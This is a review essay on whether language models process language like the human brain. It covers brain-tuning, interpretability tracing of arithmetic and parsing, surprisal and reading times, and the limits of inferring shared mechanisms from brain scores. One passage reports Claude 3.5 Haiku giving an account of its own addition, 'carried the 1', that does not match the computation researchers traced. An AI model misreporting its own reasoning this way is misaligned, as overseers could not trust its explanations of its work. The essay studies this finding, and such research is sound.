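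A better control would remove an equal amount of language information unrelated to the brain. The extra output could predict the activations of another language model or a random mixture of linguistic features. If removing the brain-related information harmed the model more than this control did, that information would be especially important for language. Without such a control, the experiment shows that the information shared by model and brain includes useful knowledge of language. The match in these data therefore doesn't consist only of sentence length, position and similar side effects, but the experiment doesn't show that resembling the brain is necessary for anything.

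The classifiers also measure what a simple read-out can find in the activations, not what the model can do. The retrained models still predicted words in the test text about as well as the control models did. They may have kept some of the seemingly lost information in a form that a simple classifier can't use, or predicting the test text may not have required it.

Another way to intervene is to disable part of a model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* describes an experiment that used the neuroscientists' localizer task to find units that respond selectively to language in 18 language models. The activity of these units also matched the human language network better. Disabling them reduced scores on language tests far more than disabling the same number of random units, which resembles the effect of a stroke in a person's language network. The parallel is imperfect because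 people with aphasia can still reason, while the review describes language and other abilities as only partly separate inside models.

### Training a model towards the brain

The opposite intervention, brain-tuning, trains a model to predict brain recordings better. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that neuroscientists should use language models as biologists use laboratory animals, by perturbing them and observing the result. Researchers can change language models in ways they can't change a person.

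Merlin and Toneva also made brain-tuned versions of their models by removing the reversal in step 4, so that the model and the brain head worked together. In every combination of model and text, the brain-tuned version scored higher than the control model on the language tests, with significant average gains in meaning and syntax. It also did better than the original pretrained model in most combinations, but worse in some. With BERT, the overall gain over the original was significant for *The Moth* but not clear for *Harry Potter*.

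Neither comparison isolates what the scans contributed. The control model was trained against a brain head, which may have harmed it even with shuffled scans, so part of the brain-tuned model's advantage could come from avoiding that harm. The original model had no extra training on the stories. A version trained towards shuffled scans, with no reversal, would separate the effect of the brain data from the effect of extra training and any harm from reversal.

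Speech models, which receive sound instead of text, seem to have more to gain. According to Merlin and Toneva, Omer Moussa and colleagues achieved the first substantial benefit of this kind in 2025, when brain-tuning significantly improved a speech model on tasks that depend on meaning. Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues had reported that speech models lack much of the information about meaning that predicts brain responses. This likely explains the difference, because brain recordings of people following a story can supply some of that information, whereas a text model has already learned word meanings from far more text than anyone could read in a scanner.

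If so, the speech model improves because the brain data contain information about meaning. Training it on a transcript of the same stories, or on a text model's activations for them, might improve it just as much and would cost far less than hours of scanning. Brain data would have special value only if they still improved the speech model after it had learned everything it could from text.

Researchers have also used brain data to improve reasoning without changing a model's weights. They used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs to push them in a chosen direction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* describes a study in which researchers chose directions shared by the model's activations and fMRI recordings of people performing tasks. Steering along these directions raised reasoning accuracy by up to 13 percentage points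 across ten models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The gains were separate from those provided by supervision with language alone, and the speech results lack this kind of evidence.

These models are much larger than most in the encoding studies, and the recordings come from tasks rather than stories, so the result extends the evidence beyond the language network. But 13 points is the largest gain, not the average. A direction can also improve a model's performance without corresponding to a step in human reasoning. For example, the scans might distinguish hard problems from easy ones, and pushing a model towards its "hard problem" state could make it work more carefully.

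## How language models compute internally and where this differs from people

Even if a model's activations predict brain responses, the model may not get from words to a result by the same steps as a person. Researchers can look for the model's steps directly because they can read and change every activation.

### Tracing a computation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When it receives "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It might have memorised this sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers tested this in three steps:

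1. **Find features.** With a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, they expressed the outputs of the model's layers as combinations of 30 million features. They labelled the features by looking at the texts that activate them. One group, for example, is active on text about Texas.
2. **Trace influence.** For this one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer. They dropped the weak links and grouped related features. What remained was a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".
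3. **Alter the features and check the output.** When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento".

The third step is necessary because activations can contain information the model never uses. The "Sacramento" result shows that the answer depends on the middle step. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, grouped features automatically and found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 such questions about capitals.

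The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among these successes. They also take the attention patterns as given, so they can trace information from one word to another but can't explain why an attention head moved it.

### How models add

Addition is a good test case because people can write down the steps of the usual method. Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 and found two main paths that run in parallel:

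| Stage | Rough-size path | Last-digit path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| The sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Among numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together determine the answer. The model carries nothing from the ones to the tens. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The rough size stayed the same and only the last digit changed, as one would expect from separate paths.

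The same features also work outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, the model had to complete the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits of the sum are again 9 and 6. The "6 plus 9" feature was active, and when the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

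The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the human method, saying that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But the features active while it produced the 95 were the same as before, so it had used a different method for this sum. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition through a separate process.

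Lindsey and colleagues compared the model with the standard written method for adding 36 and 59, in which 6 + 9 makes 15, the 1 moves to the next column, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. They did not measure how people add. They note that many people, like the model, have memorised the sums of single digits. But someone adding in their head might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, or start with an estimate. The model's method therefore differs from the one schools teach, and may differ less from how some adults add.

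#### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of them right. Their activations for a number *a* approximately follow a combination of these terms:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

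The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial that completes a turn every *T* numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix, because the position goes round while the first term keeps rising. To add two numbers, a model can add their turns on each dial and ignore complete turns:

| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
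| *T* = 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd |
| *T* = 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1, same as 0 | multiple of 5 |
| *T* = 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10, same as 5/10 | ends in 5 |
| *T* = 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the activations were exact. But 94 and 95 are less than four degrees apart on it, so a little noise could confuse them. On the dial for 10, they are 36 degrees apart. The coarse and fine dials seem to have much the same functions as the rough-size and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the two studies may be describing the same method in different terms.

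To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them sums such as 12 + 59 and replaced the activations at 12 with those the formula gives for 36. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for 95, the sum of 36 and 59. In GPT-J, the formula's activations raised the score for the new sum by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

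Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, so the trigonometry in their title is partly a hypothesis. They also point out that decimal notation is periodic, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers. The model's representation therefore has something in common with how people write numbers, even if its steps are unlike column addition.

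#### Carrying

Longer sums need some equivalent of a carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, and found that its activations vary smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the sum of all the digits to its right, each divided by 10 for every place of distance. For the tens column of 36 + 59, this is (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5. Rounding down gives the carry, 1.

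A person working from right to left knows each carry before needing it. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate the carry from columns it hasn't written yet. Wen and colleagues propose that this estimate is noisy. If the true potential is 0.98, a small overestimate would produce a carry that shouldn't be there, and the digit would be off by one. Most errors in Qwen3-4B were of this kind.

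The larger models of 2025 made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), most of their errors on long additions came from shifting one number sideways or getting a carry wrong where the digits added up to 9 or 10. These two types made up 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A noisy estimate would cause carry errors in just these borderline columns, but the errors alone don't prove that these models work like Qwen3-4B.

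Transformers can also learn steps much closer to the school method. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition add each pair of digits, use the carry from the previous column and pass on a new one. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on multiplication developed an explicit representation of the carry when a space preceded each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large pretrained models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one.

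The findings about arithmetic don't directly contradict the brain scores, which come from people reading or listening to stories and sentences, and are often measured in a language network that barely responds to arithmetic. A model could add numbers differently from people and still parse sentences as they do, so studies of parsing are more relevant to the comparison.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

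A garden-path sentence leads readers to one interpretation and then forces them to abandon it. In "After the politician signed the bill was...", most people first think the politician signed the bill. Readers slow down at "was", which shows that "the bill" is the subject of a new clause.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the features that make a model expect either a comma or "was" after "bill". The comma fits the first interpretation, and "was" fits the second. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, 65 features had the most influence for sentences of this type. Some features in the later layers detect subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. When the researchers turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at "bill", and adjusted the clause-end detectors, the model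 began to prefer "was". Altering the same number of random features had no effect.

These features resemble the categories in theories of human parsing. Features for both interpretations were also active at once. This agrees with theories in which people consider several interpretations in parallel, but not with theories in which they consider one at a time.

Other features were shortcuts, and most of the 65 just detected a particular word. One feature that responded to "the" affected the model's choice, even though the word is equally compatible with both interpretations. The list is also incomplete, since the selected features on their own exaggerated the model's preference about 3.5 times for this type of sentence and reproduced only a fifth of it for another type.

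The least human-like result came from questions about the sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. A larger model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 83% of such questions correctly for one sentence type and 71% for another. But it hardly used the grammatical features that had shaped its next-word predictions. Many of the features it used favoured the answer "yes", including some that are active on phrases like "Of course". A person would presumably answer from an understanding of the sentence, although people also often get these questions wrong.

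#### Interpretations that linger

When people abandon an interpretation of one sentence, it still affects how they complete the next one. In an experiment by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, people read a sentence like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb in the fragment an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the first sentence had ruled out the wrong interpretation.

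Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found a similar effect in 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. After a garden-path sentence, the models were more likely to give the next verb an object. This effect was about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

The effect arises because transformers never revise the activations they compute for earlier words. When the model reaches "ran", it has already computed the activations for "the deer" as the object of "hunted", and it can still retrieve them through attention as it processes later words. Ding replaced these activations with ones from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is the subject of "ran". In the two largest models tested, this removed almost all of the effect. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left most of the effect intact.

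Models and people behave similarly here, but the mechanisms may differ. Some psychologists think that readers also keep two competing representations of the sentence in memory, but nobody has shown that the brain keeps a fixed record of each word. The human-like effect appeared in the models only after controlling for punctuation. When Ding compared garden-path and comma sentences as the human study had, most Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite effect, because they had started leaving out commas and so produced garden-path sentences themselves.

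#### Mechanisms that look more human

"I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" doesn't. Linguists call the second construction an island, because "what" can't connect to the gap after "loves". Islands are important in linguistics because children learn to avoid them despite rarely hearing evidence about them. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 models with human ratings of such sentences. The strength of each model's link between "what" and the gap correlated with the ratings at 0.54 to 0.80.

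To find the mechanism in three of the models, they first identified directions in the activations that control this link in simple sentences, such as "I saw what she got". Changing the activations along the same directions also affected the link in the harder sentences, and the effect was larger the more strongly the model linked "what" to the gap. The models therefore seem to use one general mechanism and block it to different degrees. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites evidence that Pythia-6.9B uses a shared representation for seven constructions with such gaps.

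A general rule with graded exceptions is close to what many linguists propose for people. But the human data in this comparison are ratings, which don't show how people arrived at them. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest testing whether people, like their models, represent "and" differently in sentences that allow the link and in sentences that block it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also prepares for words well before it writes them. After a first line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Training a model to predict the next token can therefore lead it to plan further ahead, as a human poet does.

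### Why better predictors fit reading times worse

How long people spend reading each word provides a more direct comparison. According to surprisal theory, less predictable words take longer to process. If a model predicts words as people do, its surprisal should therefore be high where readers slow down.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Within each family, larger models predicted words better, but their surprisal fitted the reading times worse. The reading times predicted from their surprisal were too short for names and too long for function words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorise sequences from their training text, so they may give a high probability to a name that a reader would not expect.

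The amount of training seems to matter most. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models' fit to reading times peaked after about two billion training tokens and then declined. This is also roughly where next-word accuracy and brain score stopped rising together in the Pythia models. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) summarises evidence that large models learn associations for rare words that go beyond what people know. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the simpler explanation that the test texts had leaked into the training data. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the models that best fit reading times are those whose predictions resemble the statistics of short word sequences.

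*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same mismatch for fMRI data, although the activations of larger models often predict brain responses better. These results are compatible because an encoding model can use only the activations that help with prediction, while surprisal is a single number that reflects everything the model has learned.

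#### A reply from the middle layers

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the last layer. They calculated surprisal from every layer of 30 models by treating each layer's activations as if they were the model's final ones. Middle layers fitted reading times better than the last layer, according to a later paper, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026). It also points out that the 2025 analysis chose the best layer for each dataset and scored it on the same data, so that layer's advantage may be partly due to chance.

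However, chance would not easily explain the pattern across different measures. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), earlier layers better fitted fast measures, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, while deeper layers better fitted slower ones, such as a brain response known as the N400. This would be some evidence that models and readers process language in a similar order, but also that models continue processing beyond the point where their predictions resemble a reader's.

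#### Garden paths cost people far more

Surprisal also greatly underestimates how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses reading times from 2,000 people. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset", readers take over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than they do when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal rises by about 4 bits, and each bit normally corresponds to about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds.

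One possible reason is that models can consider more interpretations at once than people can. Timkey and colleagues tested this by limiting models that build explicit sentence structures to between 1 and 1,000 structures at a time. Lower limits produced larger predicted delays, but the delays were still far too small, even when the researchers removed the correct interpretation. They conclude that people probably do something extra, such as reanalysing the sentence. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) similarly attributes the delay to changes in the reader's beliefs about sentence structure rather than to the predictability of words.

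*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) weakens this conclusion by showing that a suitably trained model can have surprisal high enough to match the human delays. The failure of existing models therefore doesn't prove that surprisal theory is wrong or that people reanalyse the sentence. But the model needed special training, so the mismatch remains for models with ordinary pretraining.

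### Exact access to earlier words

Attention may contribute to these mismatches. When a transformer processes a word, its attention heads can retrieve the activations of any earlier word in the context window, the stretch of text the model receives at once. Those activations stay intact no matter how far back the word is. Kauf and colleagues point out that people, by contrast, don't retain a detailed representation of the wording they have just read.

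Suppose an unusual surname reappears after 600 words. A reader who has half forgotten it might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a surprisal of about 10 bits. A model that can look it up in the earlier text might give it a probability of 1 in 2, or 1 bit. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds of reading time, the model would predict a delay of 2 milliseconds when the reader's delay would be about 20. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* cites supporting evidence that models with unlimited context underestimate reading times in English and Japanese.

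Attention can't be the whole explanation, because small and large models in a family have the same kind of access to earlier words but differ in how well they fit reading times. Larger models may make better use of that access, but Oh's results suggest that the difference comes mainly from knowledge stored in the weights during training.

Exact access to earlier text could also make the activations less similar to brain responses. Tikochinski and colleagues found that long context windows fit brain data worse than short windows combined with a running summary of the earlier text. In a separate fMRI study of conversations, *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, prediction accuracy across the cortex first rose and then fell as the model received more context. If listeners remember the latest words in detail but only the gist of what came before, the activations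 from a long window include details that listeners have forgotten.

The fall could instead come from the regression, because activations that reflect a longer text contain more irrelevant variation. The advantage of a running summary is harder to explain this way, because the summary also contains information from much earlier in the text. The memory explanation also fits Toneva and Wehbe's finding that BERT predicted brain responses better when attention in an early layer was made uniform.

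## What can be inferred from a match

Accurate predictions of brain responses from a language model's activations don't necessarily mean that the model and the brain process information in the same way. Language models look up earlier words exactly and add numbers using a method that isn't taught in schools, yet their activations still predict brain responses to language.

### From prediction to mechanism

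Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers infer mechanism from a match. Hardly anyone disputes that if a model does what the brain does, it will predict the brain. But researchers commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they conclude that a model does what the brain does because it predicts the brain. The conclusion doesn't follow because different mechanisms can perform the same function, a principle known as multiple realisability, which most cognitive scientists accept.

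The inference would be valid if the statement also held in reverse, so that any model that predicts the brain does what the brain does. Guest and Martin point out that the reversed statement implies that a model that works differently from the brain can't predict it, which researchers don't believe. For example, GPT-2 has exact access to as many as 1,024 earlier tokens, which no listener has, but nobody takes this as proof that it can't predict brain responses.

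The undisputed statement does imply that a model that fails to predict brain responses doesn't do what the brain does. But drawing this conclusion requires recordings and an analysis good enough to detect a match, and those behind Jia's negative results on the podcast data probably weren't.

Guest and Martin want researchers to first say what mechanism they think produces the behaviour, then build a model that works this way and test whether it predicts brain responses. They distrust lists of shared properties that researchers draw up after a model has done well. Some of these properties are so general that almost any neural network has them. Calling a model "biologically plausible" doesn't help much either, because the biological mechanism is what the research is supposed to discover.

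Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a related criticism of vision research in 2022. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture are correlated, so a network that recognises objects by texture can predict activity in a brain area that responds to shape. Bowers and colleagues ask for controlled experiments that test which feature is responsible for the prediction, for example with a picture that has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The role-swapped sentences that Fodor and colleagues wrote allow the same kind of test for language.

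### How far a score should move the odds

Guest and Martin's argument shows that a match doesn't prove that the model and the brain share a mechanism. A match can still make a shared mechanism more probable, and Zhang and colleagues take a middle position of this kind. How much more probable depends on how likely the match would have been without a shared mechanism. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that some match should be expected anyway, because two systems that behave alike must represent some of the same features.

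Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the algorithm is shared) / P(result if it is not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher considers two hypotheses about a language model. Either it shares the brain's algorithm for understanding sentences, or it shares only features of word meaning. The researcher gives the first hypothesis a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

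| Result | Probability if the algorithm is shared | Probability if only word-meaning features are | Ratio | Probability of a shared algorithm afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High brain score on ordinary stories | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Model matches the brain on role-swapped sentences | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 50% |
| Model fails to match it on those sentences | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 6% |

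The high score changes the probability by one percentage point, because word meaning alone would probably have produced it too. The role-swap test can raise or lower the probability much more, because the two hypotheses predict different results.

Repeating the easy test doesn't help much. Ten high scores would raise the probability from 20% to 30% if they were independent, but they wouldn't be, because word-meaning features that are enough to predict responses to one story will probably be enough for the next. Artefacts weaken the evidence further. With the shuffled splits that Feghhi and colleagues criticised, a high score would be likely even if the model and the brain shared almost nothing.

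The role-swap test cannot distinguish a model that uses the brain's algorithm from one that fits a third hypothesis, in which the model represents both word meanings and roles but works out the roles by different steps from the brain. Both models would be equally likely to pass, so passing would not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. To tell them apart, researchers would need a result that depends on which steps the model uses.

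The same reasoning applies to evidence against similarity. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers using separate paths for the sum's rough size and its last digit. If people don't add this way, this circuit is a counterexample to the claim that training on human text produces human-like steps in every task. It is much weaker evidence about how the model parses sentences. Suppose the probability of finding such a circuit is 0.7 if the model parses as people do and 0.8 if it doesn't. (The values are close because arithmetic and language are largely separate in people.) Someone who thought human-like parsing was 50% likely should then lower that estimate to 47%.

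The number of tasks researchers examined also matters. If a model used human-like steps in 90% of tasks, a team that examined ten randomly chosen tasks would still have a 65% chance of finding at least one unhumanlike circuit. A single example of a human-like or unhumanlike circuit is therefore weak evidence about how common that kind is.

### Whether scores can identify the right model

Researchers can't check whether the model with the best brain score really is the most brain-like, because they don't know the brain's algorithm. They can check the method on artificial data from a known source. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out:

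1. They fitted a linear transformation to each model's activations so that the model predicted the human judgments as well as possible.
2. They picked one model and had it generate artificial judgments, with about as much random variation as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 models to the artificial judgments and checked whether the model that had generated them came out as the best predictor.
4. They repeated this with each of the other models as the source.

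The right model scored highest more often when there were more data, but in fewer than 80% of cases even with millions of artificial judgments. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the scores were informative. The errors occurred even though the right model was always among the candidates. Brain studies lack this advantage, because none of the language models that neuroscientists compare is a human brain.

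Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the linear transformation, which changes which objects a model treats as similar. Comparison by linear regression would not distinguish the two systems in the earlier dogs and mortgages example, because a regression can turn either into the other. The number of dimensions that the transformed features effectively use also affected which model scored highest.

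Language research has the same problem, although the 80% figure itself doesn't carry over because it comes from vision models and from judgments instead of brain recordings. Encoding models for language also use a linear fit, and they are fitted to thousands of noisy brain images rather than millions of judgments. Small differences in brain score between language models are therefore poor evidence about which one works more like the brain. A large difference, such as the one between models trained on text and models trained on protein sequences, is less likely to come from the flexibility of the fit alone.

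Avitan and Golan recommend giving up some predictive accuracy for a better chance of identifying the right model. A test can do this by requiring more than a good score in one brain area. Höfling and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, used fMRI recordings of people watching short videos to measure how closely each visual area's responses resemble those of every other area. A model that really matches an area should show the same pattern of resemblance to the other areas.

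Suppose brain area X resembles area Y strongly (0.7) and area Z weakly (0.2). Two models each match X at 0.5. One matches Y at 0.4 and Z at 0.1, and the other matches both at 0.4. An ordinary ranking by match to X would tie them, but only the first model matches Y much more strongly than Z, as X does.

In the real data, very different models matched individual areas about equally well, but the new test distinguished them. Even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce patterns that were highly stable from one person to another. Other people's brains pass the test, so noise is unlikely to explain the models' failures. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough to choose a model for predicting brain activity, but that a claim about a shared algorithm needs stronger evidence.

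Researchers could run this test on language models with existing story recordings. Jia's L-PACT has a similar requirement, but the predictions in that analysis were too weak to test it properly. The test might be less sensitive inside the language network than in the visual system. If the network's areas all carry similar information, their patterns will hardly differ, and researchers would have to include areas outside the network.

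### A shared code or a shared mechanism

The current debate is about what the evidence as a whole supports, since no one in it claims that a brain score alone proves a shared algorithm. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article in *Neuron*, defends the idea that brains and language models represent language in the same format and learn it in a similar way.

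The format is a population code, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a word in its context, and no single unit stands for a concept or a rule. Sound, grammar and meaning are all represented as positions and directions in the same space. Statistical patterns are learned from language in use, largely by predicting what comes next. Nastase and colleagues contrast this with the tradition associated with Noam Chomsky, which explains language by rules operating on symbols. On the symbolic view, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because "X loves Y" accepts any names. Nastase and colleagues reply that the words filling the slots do matter, giving the example "Pancakes love Tyler". They add that a simple rule doesn't explain why English speakers say "He drove her crazy" but not "He drove her sad", when "He made her sad" is fine. A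 language model learns such conventions the same way it learns regular grammar.

They cite several kinds of evidence that the brain does something similar:

- Individual neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features, and their responses change with the context.
- Effects of grammar and word meaning appear in the same areas throughout the language network.
- In about 100 hours of natural conversation recorded with electrodes, activations from the speech-recognition model Whisper predicted brain activity far better than symbolic features such as phonemes and parts of speech did.
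- In pairs of patients who talked to each other while electrodes recorded both brains, GPT-2's contextual embeddings captured content that appeared in the speaker's brain just before a word and in the listener's brain just after it.

The recordings from single neurons are the most direct evidence for a population code, because they don't depend on a language model. The Whisper comparison is weaker evidence. Nastase and colleagues report that phoneme categories can be partly recovered from Whisper's speech activations, and parts of speech from its language activations. The activations therefore contain much of the symbolic information and a great deal more, so they would probably predict brain responses better than symbolic features do, whether or not the brain also uses symbols.

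Nastase and colleagues write that a good prediction from an encoding model means that the model captures features that neural activity also encodes, but "does not, alone, demonstrate the brain employs a similar architecture or algorithm". They also list major differences between the models and people, including transformers' exact access to earlier text. A person would need thousands of years to read the training text of a recent GPT model. Most of the models also learn from text alone and can't act on their surroundings to see what happens, the way infants do. Nastase and colleagues say they are defending the narrower claim that the models and the brain share a format.

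They go further in their conclusion, attributing the success of language models to the computational principles that govern biological brains and describing the result as a "fully mechanistic model" that processes natural language.

Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, objects to this step. He agrees that comparing models with brains is valuable, and he finds their case against assigning each linguistic function to its own region of the cortex persuasive. But he argues that a match can only rule out some hypotheses about mechanism and can't identify the mechanism by itself. He calls this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits more than one explanation, and he sees logical, causal and computational forms of it. He also thinks their caveat about architecture and algorithm is hard to reconcile with their later talk of shared principles and a mechanistic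 model.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "mechanistic". A language model is mechanistic in the sense that researchers can inspect every calculation that leads from its input to its output. This makes it a mechanism for producing language, but the brain may use a different one. Nastase and colleagues may have meant only that the model's calculations can be inspected, but readers of an article about the brain could easily take the word to mean that the model works the way the brain does.

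A warning from Nastase and colleagues themselves also supports Murphy's objection. They write that researchers can decode grammatical categories from a language model even if those categories don't drive its computations. Similarly, researchers can find a mapping between a model's activations and neural activity even if the brain doesn't compute anything the way the model does. Nastase and colleagues also take accurate linear prediction of neural activity as a sign that the two systems have similar geometry, meaning similar distances between words, but a regression alone can't establish that similarity.

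#### What a distributed code leaves open

Even if brains and language models share a population code, we could infer little from this about the steps they carry out. Nastase and colleagues note that such codes are nearly ubiquitous in neuroscience, including in vision and movement. Static word embeddings are also distributed codes, as are the activations of a model trained on protein sequences. Guest and Martin distrust inferences from general properties like this one.

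A distributed code doesn't exclude symbols either. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that many kinds of neural network have a structure known as a tensor product representation. To build one, each word's numbers are multiplied by the numbers for its role, and the products are added up. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2) and "man" is (3, 1), while the role of agent is (1, 1) and the role of patient is (1, −1). Multiplying every word number by every role number gives:

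| Sentence | Agent's part | Patient's part | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog bit the man | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| The man bit the dog | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

Every number in the last column mixes both words, so no single unit represents "dog" or "agent". But a fixed procedure recovers the agent from any of these sums. Averaging the first two numbers, and separately the last two, gives (1, 2) for the first sentence, which is "dog", and (3, 1) for the second, which is "man". This works whichever words fill the roles, much as "X loves Y" does in the symbolic tradition. Finding a population code in the brain therefore doesn't show whether the brain follows rules.

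*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that the brain may also have symbolic structure. Language models predict brain responses well, and tensor products approximate language models well, so tensor products might also predict brain responses. The paper cautions that the brain studies and the tensor product studies used different sentences. Paris and Finn also found that 1–3% of a model's dimensions are enough to predict brain responses. Tensor products could miss those few dimensions while approximating most of the others well.

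Prediction is the other half of the proposed similarity, and Nastase and colleagues' position on it is hard to test. They say that follow-up analyses ruled out the influence of earlier words on brain scores before word onset, although they acknowledge that the debate is still active. Schönmann and colleagues showed that those controls are not enough. Nastase and colleagues also accept that brain activity before a word doesn't look like an early version of the response to it. They consider this consistent with their view because they expect the brain to anticipate a range of likely features without committing to one word. That may be true, but if early activation of the word would also have counted as evidence for prediction, its absence can't be strong evidence for it too. Nastase and colleagues need to specify a result that their view rules out.

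### Convergence on the same world

Nastase and colleagues attribute the similarity to shared language and similar ways of learning. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, offers another explanation that gives human text a smaller role. It holds that neural networks become more alike as they get better because they are all modelling the same reality. The intuition, which Mineault (2026) explains in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, is that a dense enough sample of the world is compatible with only one geometry.

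A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is asleep" both contain partial information about the same world. A vision model and a language model could therefore both learn that dogs are more like wolves than like chairs, although neither has seen the other's data. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. They expect more agreement among larger models, which can represent more of the data's structure, and among models that have to do many tasks, because fewer ways of organising information work for all of those tasks.

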